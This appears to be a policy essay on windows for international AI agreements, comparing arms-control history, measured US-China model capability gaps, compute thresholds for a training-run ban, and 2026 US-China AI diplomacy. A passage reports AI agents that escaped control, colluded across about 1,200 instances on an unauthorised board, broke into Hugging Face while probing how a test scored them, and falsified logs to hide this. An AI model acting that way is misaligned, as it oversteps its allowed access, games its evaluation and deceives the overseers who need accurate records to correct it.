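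The list's proponents conclude from examples like these that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that waiting for one is a mistake. This conclusion depends partly on what they count as adequate. A halt requires public hostility to AI development, but a more modest agreement may not. Governments with no intention of closing their reactors signed the 1986 conventions, which declare a wish to cooperate in "the safe development and use of nuclear energy". A frightening AI accident could similarly lead to a duty to report accidents, even if every government wanted to keep building AI. The proponents also left one important type of event for later work, an AI system that escapes human control altogether.

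People also have to agree that a warning has taken place. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a shock moves only those who have already worked out what it would mean. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning because of years spent thinking about what such a system would imply for everything else. A commenter on the essay cites the writer Gwern, who wrote in response to the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Behaviour that alarms one expert may look to another like a bug that the company will soon fix.

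Chernobyl left less room for that kind of argument because instruments in Sweden had measured the radiation. The IAEA's 1984 guidelines, issued two years before the accident, had also set out which events governments should report. Governments could do the same for AI now by agreeing on a list of incidents that would trigger a report or a meeting. This would take little effort and would help settle in advance whether to treat the next alarming incident as a warning or a bug.

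### When a scare speeds up the race

A shock can also make rivals compete harder. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts how Rear Admiral Rawson Bennett dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but most Americans disagreed. They had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances, including a long-range missile test that August, but a satellite overhead suggested that the next one might carry nuclear warheads. The United States responded by racing the Soviet Union into space. The two countries signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, more than nine years after the launch.

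Sputnik, like Hiroshima and the first Soviet atomic test, displayed a rival's new strength, whereas Chernobyl and the ozone hole revealed dangers that gave no government an advantage over others.

An AI accident might well reveal both a danger and a capability that governments want. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had escaped their developer's control, which is a reason for caution. They had also carried out a large hacking operation without instructions, which an intelligence agency might find impressive. Governments could draw opposite conclusions from the same event about whether to slow down, and a government that suspects its rival won't slow down has a reason to speed up. The first official interpretation may therefore matter a good deal. If the country responsible explained what went wrong, as Soviet specialists eventually did in Vienna after Chernobyl,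 its rivals would have less reason to treat the accident as a disguised weapons test.

### How many arms agreements anyone can check

Studies of disasters cannot show how often states agree to limit weapons in ordinary times. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. They ranked the agreements by how the parties checked compliance. Agreements in the top category gave an independent body such as the IAEA the right to verify compliance itself. Those in the next relied on states to report on themselves, and those in the third provided only for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all.

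Agreements with independent verification are concentrated in the 1990s, when states concluded 17 of them. They concluded none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 with no successor.

The peak came as the Cold War ended, when Moscow and Washington had large arsenals aimed at each other but were beginning to trust each other. No disaster explains this peak. Wan and colleagues say the necessary condition was mutual trust at a time of great mutual vulnerability, and that this window has closed. Their finding fits Vaynman's argument that political upheaval can make inspection acceptable. It gives less support to the warning-shot view, because fear was high for much of the Cold War while independent verification was still rare.

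The figures need some care because the researchers worked from the database during a two-day event. They also included the 1972 missile limits in the great period of independent inspection, although each superpower checked those limits with its own satellites. A drop in new treaties does not prove that states lost interest in verification, since the Chemical Weapons Convention and others were already in force by 2000 and states did not need to write them again. Still, the loss of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and of New START suggests that the decline is real.

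The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification system. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 2001 governments failed to agree on a protocol that would have added a way to check compliance. Wan and colleagues fear that states will likewise sign treaties on military AI and report on their own compliance without anyone checking.

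A list of signed agreements leaves out every arms race that ended without one, so it cannot show what share of rivals reach a deal. Coe and Vaynman are referring to that share when they call arms control rare. The 128 agreements average about one every 19 months over two centuries, but they include both bargains between bitter rivals and agreements that required their signatories to give up almost nothing.

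### How long the negotiations took

The nuclear agreements of 1956 to 1972 took between 14 months and almost ten years from the first proposal. Treaties in other fields vary even more:

| Agreement | Counted from | Concluded | Time taken | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | IAEA board's decision, May 1986 | September 1986 | 4 months | 1986 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Conference in Ottawa, October 1996 | December 1997 | 14 months | 1999 |
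| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Conference in Oslo, February 2007 | May 2008 | 15 months | 2010 |
| Montreal Protocol | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 4 months | 1989 |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | May 2025, without its annex | 3 years 5 months | Not yet |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Start of negotiations, 1973 | 1982 | 9 years | 1994 |
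| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | Start of UN work, 1949 | 1969 | 20 years | 1980 |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | First UN expert meetings, 2014 | Nothing yet | More than 12 years | – |

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly because their supporters bypassed the countries most likely to object. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN forum for such questions, works by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. In 2007 a group of states frustrated by this began their own talks on cluster munitions, known as the Oslo Process. They committed to a ban before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote and included campaign groups in the talks. Eventually 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since.

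Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They accept that the largest military powers would stay out at first, but expect the standard to influence them over time. Such a treaty may be worthwhile for a weapon that many armies could buy. It would do much less for frontier AI, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out almost all the companies it was meant to restrain.

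Slow negotiation has not done better so far. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that after more than ten years the UN experts on autonomous weapons agreed on principles, such as human responsibility for the use of force, but still disagreed about which weapons the talks should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, and most other countries wanted to drop it. In November 2026 governments gave the experts two more years to write an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that governments could not agree to negotiate a binding one, although 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

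Amodei expected rivals to match Anthropic's Mythos model within six to twelve months. Of the treaties in the table, only the convention on nuclear accidents took less time than that, and its negotiators started from guidelines that the Soviet Union had already helped to write. Governments hoping to use a brief monopoly or a sudden scare to conclude an AI treaty would need to have most of the text and a place to negotiate it ready beforehand.

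## How long an AI lead lasts and what closes a window

In April 2026, Amodei guessed that rivals would match Anthropic's Mythos model within six to twelve months. Several organisations measure this kind of lag by giving the same problems to models from different developers and working out how long ago the leader first scored as well as the follower does now. Their estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months. The lag differs from how long the leader stays in front, and a window for agreement could depend on either. American companies have stayed in front all year.

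### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average gap of about three months for October 2025.

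The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, compares countries instead. It uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each model has an ability θ and each problem has a difficulty δ. The model solves the problem with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

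CAISI (2026) judged the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and found that the most capable American models tend to lead the most capable Chinese ones by roughly that long. On a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

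In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, four to seven months behind closed models. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on hacking.

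| Measured by | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | About 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
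| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example. DeepSeek's own results imply that the model was two months behind the American frontier. It matched a model five months older on AISI's short hacking problems. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the hacking frontier. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months using tests it had chosen in advance, some of which developers could not have seen.

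Public tests make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, partly because answers leak into training data and partly because many tests have become too easy to separate good models from better ones. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished CAISI test that requires a model to rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that private tests can overstate it if the company hosting an open model runs it badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

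Followers have sped up since 2023. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months after OpenAI previewed its own. It is much less clear whether followers are still gaining. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and July 2026, while Epoch's figures show the gap widening slightly. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would reproduce the jump in hacking ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

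The gap in ability can also grow while the gap in months stays constant. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking task, in expert working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A leader seven months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower can at the slower rate, and 2.8 times as long at the faster rate.

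### Sixteen days alone

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest measured example of a brief AI monopoly. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

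OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by May AISI had seen it finish the attack in 3 of 10 attempts too. OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-5.5 before that announcement, so Anthropic may never have been the only company with a model this capable. American aircraft could detect the test that ended the four-year atomic monopoly, but a rival laboratory can have an equally capable model for weeks or months without outsiders noticing. A government may therefore believe its companies have a monopoly when they never had one.

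Anthropic pulled ahead again almost immediately. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, which centres on industrial control systems. A leading developer can therefore be the only one with a new capability even after rivals have matched its earlier one.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took longer to finish The Last Ones. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. By then, four publicly released closed models had already done so.

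One success in ten is a generous definition of catching up. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about where Opus 4.6 had been, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. These results weaken the claim, made in June in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), that freely available models had closed the gap. The cybersecurity agencies whose warning Uren discussed were right to tell organisations to prepare, but in July the best open models still lacked the most dangerous part of the skill.

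The next contender was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports Z.ai's claim that the model slightly beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though it scored only 54% to Mythos 5's 78% at turning them into working attacks. Epoch's October figure puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Counting back from its launch gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. On that evidence, the lower end of Amodei's range passed without an open model that clearly matched what he had described.

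The monopoly lasted at most 16 days for the company, just over three months for the United States by the loosest test, and more than six months by a stricter one. All these figures rest on artificial tests. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows only that a model can attack small, weakly protected networks once it has access.

### How a lead leaks

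Once developers publish a model's parameters, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publication may also make the capability cheaper to use. An attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, and would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Later in October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

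According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that allows almost any use. The delay was short, but Z.ai chose it while behind its American rivals, and no government required it. The essay in China Books Review expressed the hope that Washington and Beijing would adopt a similar repair period.

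Followers may also catch up by copying leaders' models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their outputs. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has confirmed the claim. If distillation is an important reason followers catch up, leaders could widen the gap by stopping it or by keeping their best models private. Anthropic's hope of locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months depends on stopping distillation.

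### What inspectors would have to find

The main problem diffusion creates for a treaty is that inspectors have to look for smaller training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Several existing models used only a few times the limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

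An H100, one of Nvidia's standard AI chips, can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice. At the lower rate, a run of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 53,000 chips for 100 days, which requires a very large building and a great deal of electricity. Over the same period, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 116 chips, which would fit in one room, and a run of 10^22 FLOP would need one or two. Inspectors could therefore spot the largest runs from outside, but they would need to know where the chips are to enforce the ban at its limit, so the draft depends heavily on tracking them.

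Suppose a dangerous capability first takes 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a little less than Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 460 before they could produce the capability with a training run below the ban's threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes ln 460 / ln *r* years.

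Estimates of *r* vary widely. Epoch AI's long-standing estimate is a threefold fall each year, while Ho and colleagues estimated about sixfold in December 2025. MIRI estimates 16-fold to 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, the fall in resources later developers need to reproduce what a leader has already done.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years until 4.6 × 10^26 falls below the ban | Years until it escapes monitoring too | Years until 5.8 × 10^24 falls below the ban |
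|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Epoch AI | 5.6 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 16× | MIRI, lower estimate | 2.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 60× | MIRI, upper estimate | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |

The last column shows how much depends on the starting point. The first model to reach a level rarely does so with the least compute possible. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of the figure for Grok 4. Because the two models came out less than seven months apart, these figures would imply that the compute needed falls more than 3,000-fold a year. That rate is not credible, because the estimate for Grok 4 is a guess, the margins of error on the two scores overlap almost completely, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. Still, anyone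 who started from Grok 4 in July 2025 and applied the threefold annual rate would have expected to wait about four years for a model that matched it with as little compute as Kimi K2.5.

These extrapolations are also doubtful because large savings come from inventions that arrive irregularly, and another 460-fold saving may not be available. The measured rates may also be too high. If public benchmarks overstate followers' abilities, as CAISI's results suggest, then cheap models look like closer substitutes for expensive ones than they are, and followers seem to catch up faster than they do.

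Catch-up progress also depends on having a leader to learn from, because a developer that trains its model on a leader's outputs benefits from compute that does not appear in its own total. After a halt, followers could still learn from existing models, but they would have no new leader to copy. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms, which would slow every rate in the table if it worked. The table is therefore a better guide to the effect of delaying a treaty than to how long a treaty would last once in force. At the slowest rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the end of the eight months between the two versions of the MIRI paper would match one trained with twice as much at the start. At the fastest rate, it would match one trained with 15 times as much.

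Training totals also miss some progress. KrASIA reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the entire improvement to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after its main run. A treaty would have to count that work together with the run that produced the base model, or developers could keep improving published models in separate steps. Even a perfect count would not restrict models that already exist. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year, and inspectors cannot visit everyone who owns such a chip.

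### How deeply the leaders are committed

Entrenchment is harder to measure because nobody can count the months until a leader stops wanting an agreement. The usual proxies are money, dependence and hardware.

Planned spending on data centres is the most visible thing that might close a window. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Whether a plan like this makes a treaty less likely depends on how much of the money the companies have already spent. They want to protect the investments they have made, but an agreement could save them the rest of the money, and in the bargaining models a more expensive race leaves more to gain from a deal. The data centres would also keep some of their value under the MIRI draft, because it lets people go on using existing models.

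Revenue shows a similar pattern. CAISI reports that Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, with a market value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth about $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue. Investors are paying for growth they expect from better models, so a cap on training could destroy most of the company's value even if its present income were unaffected. The leading American developers earn far more, but their investors have the same reason to object. Entrenchment therefore affects followers as well as leaders, and a Chinese government that wanted a treaty would now have to consider Chinese shareholders.

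There is no comparable figure for government dependence on AI, but there are signs that it is growing. AISI notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encourages organisations to use AI in their defences and has published advice on finding software flaws with it. This makes sense, because once open models can attack a network, its owners need better models to defend it, and the better models are the closed ones at the frontier. Diffusion can therefore cause entrenchment, since each dangerous model that spreads gives governments another reason to keep the newest one and to oppose a halt that would leave defenders with nothing better than what attackers can download.

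The last indicator is each side's share of advanced chips. The analysis cited by Anthropic put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's for 2026. If chips alone decided the lead, China would be much more than eight months behind. Smuggling, copying and better use of scarce hardware probably explain part of the difference. The figure also compares two manufacturers, so it is a poor measure of how much computing power each country's laboratories can use. Chip share may matter more later, if running large numbers of models becomes as important as training them.

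None of these figures shows whether a government would sign a treaty. In 1946 the United States had few atomic bombs and hardly any commercial stake in atomic energy, yet it would not disarm first. DuPont had a large business in CFCs and still came to support a treaty. The indicators measure what countries and companies would give up under a treaty, but willingness to sign also depends on what leaders expect to happen without one and whether they trust the other side. A sudden jump in planned spending could mean that a company expects to win or that it is afraid of losing.

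### A company's lead and a country's lead

Most of the measurements above cover models that companies have released, so they don't directly show the balance of power between states. OpenAI's success with GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's monopoly but didn't change the American lead over China. The divide between open-weight and closed models isn't a divide between countries either, since OpenAI releases the weights of some models and Chinese companies keep some private. The four-month gap that Epoch measured in May and the eight-month gap that CAISI measured that month are therefore gaps of different kinds.

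States also do not own the models their companies build. The US government's CAISI has tested versions of American models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. But the government could not offer Mythos to China without Anthropic's consent or a way to compel the company. A Chinese ministry can, however, download an American open-weight model as easily as anyone else.

Unreleased models make the American lead over China uncertain. Testers measure the lead from public releases, so the true gap could be longer if American companies hold back their strongest models and shorter if Chinese companies do. After a few cases like GPT-5.5, neither government can be confident that the published figures describe what its rival has. This could favour a deal by leaving both sides unsure who will win, or hinder one by letting each believe it is secretly ahead.

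A country's lead also depends on who else is developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would take a couple of years to catch up. The second estimate is more useful for a treaty between Washington and Beijing, because as long as the two governments are that far ahead of everyone else, they can agree between themselves and bring in others afterwards.

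### Whether there is time to negotiate

An eight-month lead is shorter than every negotiation counted earlier except the one on reporting nuclear accidents. If the US government had opened talks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Anthropic would have lost its monopoly before the delegations agreed on an agenda.

A short-lived monopoly can still be useful in bargaining, because the leader keeps gaining new ones. A government that doesn't use its lead in April has another model to bargain with by autumn. But it cannot build the talks around a particular model. An offer to let Chinese firms check their code with Mythos is worth a lot in April and much less once Kimi or GLM can do the same job. A reciprocal rule, such as a repair period for every new model past an agreed threshold, keeps its value through several changes of leader.

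The window for a cap on training is longer, but it is shrinking. At the slowest rate in the table, a capability that takes 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP would stay above the MIRI ban's threshold for more than five years, at least twice as long as the Montreal Protocol took to negotiate. At the fastest rate, it would fall below the threshold in 18 months. Capabilities that developers can already produce with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below it sooner at every rate, so a treaty that took three years to conclude would need a lower limit than the one its negotiators started with. Scher and colleagues would allow the parties to change the thresholds during the negotiations and after the treaty takes effect. But each reduction would extend the rules to smaller groups of chips and more chip owners, who would also have to be persuaded.

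## What governments agreed on AI from 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, governments issued several joint declarations on AI, created two United Nations bodies, agreed to set up a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, and concluded one binding treaty. The treaty does not restrict the training of powerful models, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. This period included a close race, an alarming accident and a brief monopoly, so it is an early test of all three claimed windows.

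### Declarations and one treaty

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but took on no legal obligations.

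Later summits moved away from that subject. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 others signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the technology's benefits. This shift fits the idea that governments agree most easily before they know who will win, but the change of American president in January 2025 explains it at least as well.

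The binding treaty came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, two years and five months after the drafting committee first met. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. Governments that ratify it must make sure public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They can choose how to deal with risks from private companies. The convention does not cover national defence and lets governments exempt national security, so it leaves out most of what rivals are competing over.

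The United States and China discussed AI separately. Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on it, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they signed nothing. The promise required little of either government, because neither had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine. The AI talks then lapsed until 2026.

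The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members report each year on the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue. Neither body can make decisions that bind states. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take "centralized control" of AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

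In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. As of December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its voluntary principles, and the United States and China were not among them.

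### The Beijing summit and the Hugging Face attack

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and Trump invited Xi to Washington in the autumn. The Heritage Foundation, in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), counts few major new deals. The two governments did agree to resume talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials think such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. That would give Washington a reason to hold talks even if it did not want an agreement.

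OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. The agents also falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA.

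Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, reported in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

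### Calls to slow down

The incidents strengthened a worry inside the companies that AI systems would soon do much of the work of building their successors and improve faster than anyone could check them. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace "as soon as possible", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow future development when necessary.

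When Amodei published his own plan on 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. These promises were more concrete than the letter, which had not specified how governments should set or enforce a pace. Neither company formally paused development.

The calls came from American companies, most of which were ahead. Under the veil-of-uncertainty argument, a leader should lose interest in limits, so support from two leaders is slight evidence against it. But a company that sells access to today's models could also benefit from a slowdown that held back its competitors, and it risks little by making a voluntary promise before anyone has agreed on a mechanism.

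### What each government asked of the other

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side in the AI talks, publicly rejected a pause on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken literally, his statement leaves open what Washington would do if China agreed to pause too, and the Center for American Progress thinks Chinese cooperation could change the calculation. But China's unwillingness could equally have been a convenient reason for refusing.

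Around the same time, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published a post that observers took as a list of Beijing's conditions. CCTV said that the two sides should separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States should first prove that any rules would apply to its own companies. It named Anthropic and asked why the US government had not investigated such firms and required them to accept outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

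The Center for American Progress argues that the United States had already met most of the second condition. The Trump administration had in effect begun licensing frontier models. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. State attorneys general were investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. But the administration kept the terms of its framework secret, so Beijing could not check what American companies had to do.

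As in 1946, each government wanted the other to move first. A country that restrained its own companies first could lose its lead, and the two sides would probably have faced the question of chip controls as soon as they tried to apply the CCTV condition about separating security from competition.

### The Washington summit

US and Chinese officials met in New York on the weekend before Xi arrived in Washington for his state visit of 23 to 25 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the exchanges on AI were part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats.

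In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The two governments described these in almost the same words but gave the dialogue different names. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and wants official documents to use "super intelligence" for all AI (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The White House said the next round would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026". Trump said Xi seemed to like his term, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected "the US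 side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*).

Neither text is legally binding. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, and *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) sums up the visit as a two-month extension of the trade truce "and warm words". The dialogue resumed what Biden and Xi had started in 2023. The channel was new between the two countries and is the part most similar to the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, though the convention was binding.

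For the channel to work, each government would also have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents to it, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. He thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would likely trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

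Nobody could have mistaken the July attack for an act of war, but other AI incidents could be mistaken for one, and they are a stronger reason for the channel. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts warned before the summit that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, leaving one government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Both governments would want a channel for such emergencies even if neither intended to slow down AI development.

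Immediately after the summit, Trump refused to put "brakes" on AI and claimed that the US led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In May, his own government's testers at CAISI had measured a lead of about eight months.

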